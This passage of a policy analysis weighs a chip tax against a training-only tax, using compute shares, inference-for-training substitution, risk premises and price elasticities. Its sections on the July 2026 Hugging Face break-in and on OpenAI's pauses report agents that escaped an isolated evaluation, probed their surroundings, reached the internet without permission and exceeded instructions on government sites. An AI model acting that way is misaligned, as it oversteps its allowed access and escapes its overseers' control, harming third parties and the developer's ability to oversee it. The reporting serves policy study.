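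| Synthetic data written for another company | Exempt | Taxed | Exempt |
| A small model learning by distillation | Taxed | Taxed | Taxed |
| Testing a half-trained model | Exempt | Taxed | Taxed |
| A safety test by an outside institute | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Agents writing code for a new training method | Exempt | Taxed | Taxed |
| Staff using a model for payroll | Exempt | Exempt | Taxed |
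| Fine-tuning a model for a customer | Taxed | Taxed | Exempt |

The choice of test could more than double the tax base. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, guessed that in 2026 a leading developer would put 40 per cent of its computing into training runs (16 points for pretraining and 24 for post-training), 20 per cent into synthetic data, 6 per cent into experiments, 4 per cent into research agents, 28 per cent into serving customers and 2 per cent into monitoring. If four-fifths of post-training is inference and every experiment changes parameters, an operation test, which taxes only computing that changes parameters, would cover about 27 per cent of the total. A purpose test would cover 70 per cent, which is everything except serving customers and monitoring.

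Dean calls his split a best guess. His figure for research experiments, 4 per cent of OpenAI's computing in 2024, is doubtful because it is far below Epoch AI's later estimate. He may have counted many trial runs as training runs. Moving computing between the two categories would hardly affect the comparison, because both tests tax experiments that change parameters.

An inspector with access to a developer's logs would have some clues about whether a chip was writing attempts for training or serving users. Gholipour and colleagues note that when a model writes attempts, the developer decides when the problems arrive, the same problems recur, and the parameters change between batches. The system also has to record each token's probability for the update. But the same chip can do both jobs. ROSE, one of the systems in their survey, uses idle chips from customer serving to write attempts, so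 a chip's tax status could change several times a day.

### How much inference replaces a tenfold cut in training

Even with a perfect line between training and inference, developers can use one in place of the other to a degree, because a weaker model often does better if it has more time to reason or more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts include at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten therefore has a 90 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 22 attempts. The user still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a computer program with automatic tests but much harder for advice about a tenancy dispute.

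Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) made an early attempt to measure this tradeoff in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for Epoch AI before developers released the first reasoning models. They studied five techniques, including repeated attempts, step-by-step reasoning and the look-ahead search that game-playing programs use. Their estimates for models of the GPT-4 generation varied greatly by task.

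| Kind of task | Cut in training compute | Extra inference for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special knowledge | 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks with several steps, or that split into easier parts | About 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checks, such as code and formal proofs | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

Later work mostly supports the first row. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which draws partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, suggests that using ten times the inference often improves a model as much as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining. Making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining would then take 10 to 100 times the inference.

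Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the trade-off between training and inference by comparing groups of newer leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,300 tokens of inference, and models trained with a tenth as many used 1.6 million. He concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

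The increase in tokens also overstates the increase in computing, because a smaller model needs less computing per token. If developers split training compute between model size and data in the standard way, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the computing. But the groups contain models from different dates, and some of the smaller ones may have done well because of better training methods. The estimate also comes from comparing groups of models on one benchmark, so the computing actually needed to replace training could be higher or lower.

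Extra inference substitutes less well for training as tasks get harder. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every level of inference. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on tau2-bench, an easier test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the developer has a good way of scoring answers. That advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

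Inference may be an even better substitute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord studied OpenAI's chart of its o1 model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. He found that using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. He estimated that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI agrees that inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already do, but doubts the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's compute axes, the data points are few, and better training methods have probably raised the return on reinforcement learning since.

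### Why a developer might spend similar amounts on both

The ability to trade training for inference also affects how a developer should divide its computing. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a developer that uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training allows a tenth of the inference with no loss of quality, the developer can use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 units to 20. A developer that starts with 100 units for training and 1 for inference can make the same saving by shifting computing the other way. Under this tradeoff, total computing is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts.

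When the exchange rate between training and inference compute is not one for one, the split that minimizes total compute is unequal. Suppose it takes β orders of magnitude of training compute to save α orders of magnitude of inference compute. For any small t, the developer can change training compute from T to 10^(βt)·T and inference compute from I to 10^(−αt)·I and keep the same quality. The total is lowest when a small change in t leaves it essentially unchanged, which happens when βT = αI. Training's share of the total is then α/(α + β). At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 to 1 (α = 1.4, β = 1), training should take 58 per cent. The exchange rate would have to be ten to one to justify a tenfold difference between training and inference compute.

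This prediction is weaker than it may seem, because it assumes that the developer knows how much demand its model will attract and can still trade training compute for inference compute at the amounts it has chosen. If the developer has already used every method of reducing inference compute, demand alone can push inference far above training. The argument also covers only one model's training and use, so it does not explain a developer's spending on experiments. OpenAI's even split between R&D and serving users in 2025 may partly reflect this logic, but it could easily have other causes.

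Developers seem to consider expected use when they train models. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla is that the best model for a given training budget has about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. A smaller model trained on more data, which researchers call overtrained, is cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have shrunk by about 40 per cent a year relative to the size implied by the Chinchilla ratio. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 models and found that a developer planning many attempts per question does best with a much smaller model and far more data, because each attempt is then cheaper. However, all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tests were easy. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which leaves out the cost of identifying the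 right one.

### What a tax on training alone would do

A tax on training alone would lead developers to use less training and more inference, because the two are substitutes. In Epoch AI's formula, a tax at rate τ on training means that the developer minimises (1 + τ)T + I instead of T + I, and the best ratio of training to inference falls from α/β to α/(β(1 + τ)). If a developer spends 100 units on each and can exchange them one for one, a 20 per cent tax on training would lead it to cut training to 91 units and raise inference to 110, with no loss of quality. If the tax doubled the cost of training, the developer would choose 71 units of training and 141 of inference. A uniform tax would not change the ratio, because it would raise the cost of both by the same proportion.

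Developers can make a model cheaper to run by overtraining it, which means training a smaller model on more data. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that a developer could cut a model's inference cost about fivefold by spending 16 times as much on training, and developers have since moved in that direction. If training were taxed, an obvious first response would be to move back toward larger models trained on less data. Those models would perform as well as before but cost every customer more to use, so a tax meant to spare deployment would still make it more expensive.

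Developers could make other substitutions, depending on the test an inspector uses. Under an operation test, a developer could shift compute from pretraining to the attempts in reinforcement learning, which go untaxed. Qin and colleagues note that some researchers already use 512 or more attempts per problem. A purpose or customer test would remove that option, but the developer could still let the finished model reason for longer.

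Replacing training with inference saves the most when few people will use the model. Suppose a model costs 100 units to train and 1 unit to run for a small research team. Cutting training tenfold and increasing inference 25-fold would lower the total from 101 units to 35. If the model instead costs 100 units to run because it serves the public, the same change would raise the total from 200 units to 2,510. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to offer the public models that are cheap to run, and to use more capable, inference-heavy versions internally or for a few customers. A tax on training could widen the gap between public and internal models, which matters if internal inference is itself dangerous.

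### Where the substitution stops

Test-time compute only helps a model that training has made capable enough to use it. A model with no chance of solving a problem in one attempt also has no chance in a million attempts, since 1 − (1 − 0)^k is zero for any k. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of test-time compute, including many of those that METR, a research group, uses to measure the length of tasks AI can complete. Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, so cutting this training would reduce the value of the extra inference meant to replace it.

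Models that can use extra inference also reach a plateau. Ruiloba Portilla found one in every half-year of releases he studied, and in most of them the models that used the most tokens did not have the best scores. On most benchmarks, though, newer models benefit from more inference before they reach the plateau. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that training and inference compute can be traded for each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson thought a combination of techniques could make up for at most a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in training compute, except on tasks where answers are easy to check.

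A tax would rarely require nearly that much substitution. A developer facing a 20 per cent tax only has to replace a tenth of its training, which is well within every estimate of the span. But a developer that wants better performance than any existing model can reach with more inference probably has to get it through training, whatever the tax.

The inference cost of reaching a given level of performance also keeps falling. Scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold, after allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, and that such costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Substituting inference for training could therefore become affordable within two years where it is too expensive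 today. But much of the saving comes from distillation and from training models to reason more briefly, and a tax on training would slow both.

The output of inference can also become training data, which may stretch the limits further. A developer lets a model reason at length about hard problems, keeps the best answers and trains a model of similar size to produce them directly. The new model starts from a higher level, and the developer repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, improved in a similar way. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place, since models have become cheaper to run, but finds no direct evidence that developers have made it work. If they did, a tax based on an operation test would cover only the step in which each new model learns. Under either of the other tests, the tax would also cover generating the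 answers, if the developer did so in-house.

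## Is the danger in training and the benefit in use?

Drawing a line between training and inference is worth the trouble only if most of the danger lies on one side of it. People who object to taxing both the rack that trains a frontier model and the rack that reads insurance forms assume that it does. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Training gives a model its dangerous capabilities, and running the model adds little to them.
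2. Once a dangerous model exists, it is too late to prevent the harm, because other people can copy it.
3. Most training adds to the danger.
4. Most inference is safe and useful.

If all four premises were true, a tax on inference would raise costs for users without improving safety. The premise about ordinary use is the easiest to defend, and the one about most training is the hardest.

### Training gives a model most of its capability

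There is a good case for the premise about capability. A new level of capability usually has to come from training, because extra inference can replace training only up to a point. A few companies also do most of the training, while people run the finished models billions of times, so a policy aimed at training has far fewer decisions to influence.

Lawmakers have mostly reasoned that the danger is in training and the benefit in use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. Toby Ord explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that such thresholds are appealing because they single out the few models that might be dangerous and leave the rest alone, without anyone having to judge how people use them.

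Ord also explains how inference undermines the thresholds. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the inference would perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27. Ord accepts that many current techniques stop helping long before that point. But someone who wants a single dangerous answer needs the extra inference for only one task.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds no rules for inference in the EU, US or UK threshold schemes, and describes two more ways in which capability moves out of the training run. Developers use software to give a modest model tools and a memory, and they compress models until they run on consumer hardware. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first screen. Hooker, whom Ansari cites, is more critical and argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and that more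 training compute does not always mean more risk.

These criticisms weaken the case for a threshold more than the case for a tax. A developer that stays just under a threshold avoids the rule entirely, but one that trains with a hundredth of the computing still pays about a hundredth of the tax. If it makes up the difference with inference, a uniform tax also covers the chips used for inference, while a tax on training alone does not.

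### Harm that nobody can undo

A trained model is a file, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, it pointed out that nobody can recall a model's weights (its parameters) after release, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. This is probably the best reason to act before a dangerous model exists, and it fits Faivre and Cen's advice to tax irreversible harms close to production.

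However, their example of an irreversible harm is a frontier model that anybody can use without guardrails. Training makes that harm possible, but the harm begins when somebody releases or steals the model. A tax on training can delay dangerous models or reduce their number, but it gives developers no reason to guard the ones they already have.

Theft would also matter less if models came to depend more on inference. Ord imagines training compute staying at the level of GPT-4 while the inference used for each task grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, and would still need many chips to use it on the owner's scale. Access to chips for inference would limit the danger more than access to chips for training. That is a safety reason to tax inference, at least if the thief buys chips where the tax applies. But training compute has grown, contrary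 to Ord's scenario. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes a tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning during the company's work on reinforcement learning.

### Misuse and the price of a query

A model that could help somebody build a weapon may do no harm until somebody asks it to. Some inference is therefore dangerous, but taxing inference might not prevent the harm. Suppose a criminal spends $200 on a model while planning a cyberattack. If a 10 per cent chip tax raised the price of the service by the full 10 per cent, the attack would cost $20 more. The increase would probably be smaller, because chips are only part of the service's cost. A student or a small charity is more likely than the criminal to cut back in response. Identity checks on customers seem better suited to the problem, and Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to make them, much as banks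 do.

A tax might do more to limit the scale of use. Ord considers the number of copies a developer can run on the day a model is ready important, because it determines how much change the model can cause at once. He cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If each task needed 100 times the inference, the same chips could run only 1 per cent as many copies. A 10 per cent tax would also reduce the number of copies, but only by about 9 per cent for a developer with a fixed chip budget.

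### The Hugging Face break-in

Events in 2026 provide more direct evidence about where danger arises. In July, during OpenAI's internal tests of cybersecurity skills, AI agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered it the most severe event the company had seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

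OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company kept for internal use, and no customer was involved. The agents broke in during an evaluation, which is inference, but the causes go back to training. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission. OpenAI thinks the training may have encouraged the probing by rewarding it.

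Some agents had reached the internet without permission during training runs in May. Under an operation test, those episodes would count as inference too, because the agents were attempting tasks.

Test-time compute also contributed, since agents that reasoned for exceptionally long periods were responsible for most of the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Some agents kept working on tasks that may have been impossible and turned to riskier methods instead of giving up.

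A uniform tax would cover both the training run and the evaluation. A training-only tax would cover the evaluation under a customer test but not under an operation test. A purpose test could support either result, because OpenAI ran the evaluation to find out what the models could do and what safeguards they would need before deployment.

The setting also made a large difference. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. This suggests that serving a model to customers is safer than running the same model internally, although the figure is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of misbehaviour in one evaluation.

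### What OpenAI paused

A developer knows more than outsiders about its own risks, so what it stops after an incident is also evidence of where the danger lies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the July break-in. It paused frontier inference in its research clusters wherever a model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

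In September another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The announcement came within hours of a disclosure that OpenAI agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions over the summer, though they do not appear to have exposed non-public information. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

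Both pauses included both training and inference. Most of the work that OpenAI stopped involved a frontier model that could act with tools inside the company's own systems. OpenAI says the July events did not affect the availability of its products. This is weak evidence that serving customers is safe, because a company loses more revenue by switching off a product than by pausing research.

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, which it considered the most dangerous work, and did not monitor the evaluations that led to the break-in. If a developer can misjudge which of its own workloads are dangerous, a legislature writing exemptions years in advance could easily do the same.

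As models improve, more of the danger may also arise before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, meaning they could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For models with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, it also requires safeguards during development. On this view, a weaker model is dangerous mainly after release, but a stronger one can be dangerous earlier. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

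### Agents that help to build the next model

Internal inference can also increase risk without a break-in, by speeding up research. In one internal evaluation, an OpenAI model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI reports that this inference produced a new schedule for shrinking the corrections to the parameters towards the end of training, which significantly improved the result.

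Agents like this still need a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. But OpenAI warns that safety work may not keep pace as such agents improve.

If research agents speed up the development of the next frontier model, a tax meant to delay that model should apply to the chips that run them. Dean guessed that a leading developer would use only 4 per cent of its computing for such agents in 2026, but their effect on the pace of research could be disproportionately large.

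Progress inside a laboratory is also harder for outsiders to see. Ord reads the threshold in the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight only once a company deploys a model, so he worries that companies could secretly use inference to train much more capable models. Ansari cites Pistillo's different reading, that the Act covers internal deployment with narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical rules for internal inference are undeveloped.

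### Training that adds little danger

Nobody knows how much of the world's AI training is for frontier models, but the earlier estimates give a range if frontier R&D takes about 26 per cent of the world's AI computing. If all of that R&D is training and Deloitte's forecast is right, frontier models account for about 79 per cent of training. If half of the R&D is inference and training is half of all AI computing, which is consistent with McKinsey's forecast, they account for 26 per cent. The rest of training includes work on models that rank videos or detect fractures in X-rays.

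Useful models often need little computing. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that specialised systems have achieved impressive results with far less computing than frontier models use, and recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls. They also warn that some narrow, low-compute models could be dangerous, for example in military use. A tax on chips or on training would do little to discourage those models, because a developer that needs few chips owes little tax.

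A tax on all training would also discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs. Faivre and Cen note that almost every company that builds on another developer's model has to train it further, and that such a tax could push them towards off-the-shelf models. A hospital might then summarise patients' notes with a general chatbot, even though a model fine-tuned on its own records would make fewer mistakes.

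Some frontier training reduces danger. Since the July break-in, OpenAI has been developing training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it now rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. A tax on training would make this work more expensive.

Other safety work uses inference. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored, though the amount varies widely. If 10,000 chips ran monitored agents, the monitors would need about 2,000 more, and a 10 per cent tax on $30,000 chips would add $6 million to the cost of those 2,000. A training-only tax would probably exempt the monitors but not the retraining, while a uniform tax would apply to both.

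### Most use is ordinary

Suppose one in 100,000 of OpenAI's billion or so users wants to do serious harm. That would be 10,000 people, enough to alarm governments, but the other 99.999 per cent would be asking about recipes, spreadsheets and homework. Each harmful user would need to use about 1,000 times the average amount of computing for the group to account for 1 per cent of the total.

Supporters of a chip tax who want to slow job losses might not consider all the remaining use beneficial. But the premise is sound for frontier risk, because a tax on serving customers would fall almost entirely on people who don't pose that risk.

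### Four groups of computing

Training and inference can each be risky or ordinary, which gives four groups. Risky training creates or extends frontier capabilities. Risky inference uses a frontier model in a way that could cause severe harm or speed up development of the next model. Neither a chip tax nor a training-only tax applies to a compressed model running on a laptop. For work on newly bought accelerators, what a training-only tax covers depends on whether the inspector classifies the work by operation, purpose or customer.

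| Group | Examples | Does a uniform tax reach it? | Does a training-only tax reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky training | A frontier reinforcement learning run | Yes | Yes, but an operation test exempts the model's attempts |
| Ordinary training | A fracture detector; a video recommender | Yes | Yes, but a customer test exempts fine-tuning for a client |
| Risky inference | Research agents; cyber evaluations; a customer planning an attack | Yes | Operation test: no. Purpose test: research agents and perhaps evaluations. Customer test: internal work, but not the customer's attack |
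| Ordinary inference | Reading insurance forms; a developer's own payroll | Yes | No, but a customer test taxes the payroll work |

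## Which use shrinks when chips cost more?

A chip tax shrinks training or inference only if it makes computing more expensive for the companies that do them. The chipmaker might absorb some of the tax by lowering its price, and developers pay the rest. How much they cut training or inference depends on how much of each was barely worth its cost before the tax. Most of the tax falls on whichever uses more chips, but developers may cut the other more.

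### How much of the tax would buyers pay?

Nvidia could afford to absorb a large tax. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). On a $30,000 chip, that margin implies a production cost of about $7,500. If the government introduced a 25 per cent tax and Nvidia cut its price to $24,000, the buyer would still pay $30,000 and Nvidia would still make about $16,500 on the chip.

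Whether Nvidia would do this depends on how its sales respond to price. The table shows three possibilities for the same chip, assuming Nvidia sets the most profitable price.

| How the market behaves | Nvidia receives | Buyer pays | Increase for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply is fixed, and the price already matches demand to supply | $24,000 | $30,000 | None |
| Each extra $1,000 on the price loses the same number of sales | $24,750 | $30,938 | 3% |
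| Each extra 1% on the price loses the same percentage of sales | $30,000 | $37,500 | 25% |

If every $1,000 increase in price loses Nvidia the same number of sales, each 1 per cent increase loses a larger percentage of its sales as the price rises, so Nvidia does better to absorb most of the tax. If every 1 per cent increase loses the same percentage of sales, Nvidia's best price is a fixed multiple of its costs, and the buyer pays the whole tax. It is hard to know which case is closer to the truth. The buyer's share also depends on the form of the tax. In the first case, the percentage tax adds $938 to the buyer's price, but a fixed tax of $7,500 per chip would add $3,750, because Nvidia cannot reduce a fixed tax by charging less.

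Supply was tight in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects capacity to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027 (quoted in Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*, 2026). By May the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 per cent in the year, according to Epoch AI. If factories and memory suppliers limit the number of chips, and Nvidia already charges as much as buyers will pay for them, Nvidia bears the tax.

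But a shortage may also mean that Nvidia charges less than it could. Suppose buyers would take every available chip at $40,000, but Nvidia charges $30,000 to keep good relations with its customers. It could then add the full $7,500 tax to its price without losing a sale. Developers would pay the tax and buy as many chips as before, so total computing would not fall in this case either.

Over several years, the tax would probably affect supply more. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. Nvidia has already promised to buy the memory, so it has a strong reason to sell the chips that use it, even at a lower price after tax, but it could order less in later years. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres and presumably pay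 less above production cost than Nvidia's customers do, which leaves less margin to absorb a tax.

The examples that follow assume that buyers pay the whole tax, so they probably overstate the response during a shortage.

### From the price of chips to the cost of computing

If buyers pay all of a 25 per cent tax and chips make up half the cost of computing, computing costs rise by 12.5 per cent. Half seems reasonable as a share of investment, based on a rough check against Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, or about $430 billion a year. That is about 43 per cent of the $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach in 2026. The 43 per cent includes networking equipment and ordinary processors, which an accelerator tax would not cover, but omits accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD.

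The chips' share of annual costs may be higher, because chips go out of date sooner than buildings. Suppose a company spends $50 on chips that last five years and $50 on everything else in the data centre. Electricity adds about $1.70 a year, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and with the power use that Epoch AI assumes for an H100. If everything else lasts 15 years, chips make up 67 per cent of the annual cost. If it lasts only five, they make up 46 per cent. The tax would raise computing costs by 12 to 17 per cent across these two cases. A developer that rents its chips also pays the cloud company's profit, which lowers the chips' share of its bill.

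### Why the larger use need not shrink more

A developer has divided its chips well when the last chip in training is worth as much to it as the last chip serving customers. If the last serving chip were worth $40,000 and the last training chip $35,000, the developer could gain $5,000 by moving one chip from training to serving. If it can buy as many chips as it likes, it will keep buying until the last chip in each use is worth about what a chip costs.

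If the cost of a unit of computing rises from $100 to $112.50, the developer drops any experiments and any customer serving worth less than $112.50 per unit. Each use shrinks by the amount of its work that was worth between $100 and $112.50 per unit, which can differ greatly between two uses of the same size.

The price sensitivity, or elasticity, of a use is roughly the percentage by which it falls when its cost rises by 1 per cent. If a use has a constant sensitivity of ε, a 12.5 per cent rise in costs reduces it to 1.125^(−ε) of its former size. If the sensitivity is 0.5 for training and 1.5 for inference, training falls by about 6 per cent and inference by about 16 per cent. If those values are reversed, training falls by about 16 per cent and inference by about 6 per cent.

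The table applies both versions to a developer that divides its computing as Anthropic did in early 2026, with 66 units for training and research and 34 for serving customers.

| | Serving is more sensitive | Training is more sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research after the tax | 62.2 units | 55.3 units |
| Serving after the tax | 28.5 units | 32.1 units |
| Training's share of the tax bill | 69% | 63% |
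| Training's share of the reduction | 41% | 85% |

Training pays about two-thirds of the tax in both versions, but its share of the reduction doubles when the sensitivities change places.

The calculation assumes that the developer can buy every chip it is willing to pay for, but Anthropic has been short of computing power. If a developer cannot get another chip that would be worth $60,000 to it, a $7,500 price increase will not make it order fewer. By contrast, a university laboratory with a fixed computing budget can buy 11 per cent less computing when costs rise by 12.5 per cent, however valuable the lost work is.

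The two uses also depend on each other. A better model is worth more to a company with many customers, so a large fall in serving would reduce the incentive to train the next model.

### How customers respond to prices

Most of the evidence on demand for model output comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses its data to compare companies that host the same open-weight models. In a simple comparison across models, a 1% higher price went with 0.55% less use, but this understates the effect of price because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model on the same day, and allowing for lasting differences between hosts, raised the estimate to 1.11%, with a margin of error from about 0.7% to 1.5%.

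Even the estimate of 1.11 probably overstates the short-run response to a chip tax. When one host raises its price, customers can move to another host of the same model, but a tax would raise costs for every host. Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market to be substantially less sensitive to price. OpenRouter also chooses the host for some requests automatically, partly by price, so the estimate may partly reflect its routing rules. The response could be larger in the longer run, because companies take time to decide whether to use AI at all.

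Results from other analyses of OpenRouter data vary. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, finds a price sensitivity of almost exactly one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, concludes that overall demand responds little to price, although use by hobbyists and developers' automated systems is very sensitive to cost. Part of its evidence is that expensive models get heavy use, but that could be because they are better.

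A sale in the summer of 2026 produced much larger changes. From 27 July, OpenRouter sold two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, at half price. Three days later OpenAI cut its own prices, by 20 per cent for Terra and roughly 80 per cent for Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made the models cheaper to run and was under pressure from inexpensive Chinese models. The combined discounts were 60 and 90 per cent, and OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. If the discounts caused the whole increase, the sensitivities were about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

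The discounts probably did not cause all of the growth in the two models' use. The models were less than three weeks old when the sale began, so their use would have grown anyway, and it was a further 38 per cent higher in the six days after the sale ended. OpenRouter also found that about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came at the expense of other companies. A discount on two models mainly shows whether customers will switch models, which would do little to help them avoid a tax on every accelerator.

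Some customers could still reduce their computing by choosing a smaller model. Tunguz calculates that the most expensive group of models costs 13 times as much as the cheapest for about a fifth more measured intelligence. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, everyday users will move to smaller models, leaving the largest for work that justifies their price, such as coding. Computing use could therefore fall by more than the number of questions people ask.

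### The same increase at Anthropic and at a cheap host

These sensitivities concern the price of a model's output, and computing is only part of that price. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue, so serving cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. A 12.5 per cent rise in computing costs would add less than 2 cents to that. For a company that hosts open-weight models and spends 70 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, the same rise would add almost 9 cents.

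The 70-cent figure is an illustration, but it fits the limited evidence. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimated that companies hosting Meta's Llama 3 models in 2024 charged less than twice what the GPUs cost to rent, so computing took more than half of their revenue. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI serves its GPT models at a 50 per cent gross margin and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 sells for close to what it costs to run.

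The table shows what would happen if each seller raised its price by exactly the extra cost and its customers had the price sensitivity of 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues measured. For the GPT models, it treats the whole cost of serving as computing cost.

| Seller | Computing per dollar of revenue | Extra cost per dollar | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 15 cents | 1.8 cents | 2% |
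| GPT models, on Epoch AI's guess | 50 cents | 6.3 cents | 7% |
| Open-weight host, illustrative | 70 cents | 8.8 cents | 9% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 88 cents | 11.0 cents | 11% |
| A host that sells at cost | 100 cents | 12.5 cents | 12% |

On these assumptions, the sensitivity of Anthropic's serving to computing costs is about 0.17. It would reach the 1.5 in the earlier example only if its customers' price sensitivity were nearly 10.

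But Anthropic might raise its prices by more than the extra cost. If it kept the same percentage margin, prices would rise by the full 12.5 per cent and use would fall by about 12 per cent. A smaller increase seems more likely, because developers of closed models have rarely adjusted prices to costs. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 per cent of weeks and open-weight models in 10.5 per cent. When demand exceeded supply in 2026, Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. Prices have become less stable since that study, however. OpenAI cut its prices within weeks of a launch, and Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 5.

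Anthropic's margin could also change quickly, as the fall from 88 cents to 15 in one year suggests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) warns that Anthropic's computing commitments could reduce its margins if demand slows, because its customers can leave at any time. If serving took 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, a 12.5 per cent rise in computing costs would add almost 4 cents.

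Free access brings in no revenue to cover the extra cost, which would have been up to $80 million for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Anthropic might tighten the limits on free users, even if paying customers noticed no change.
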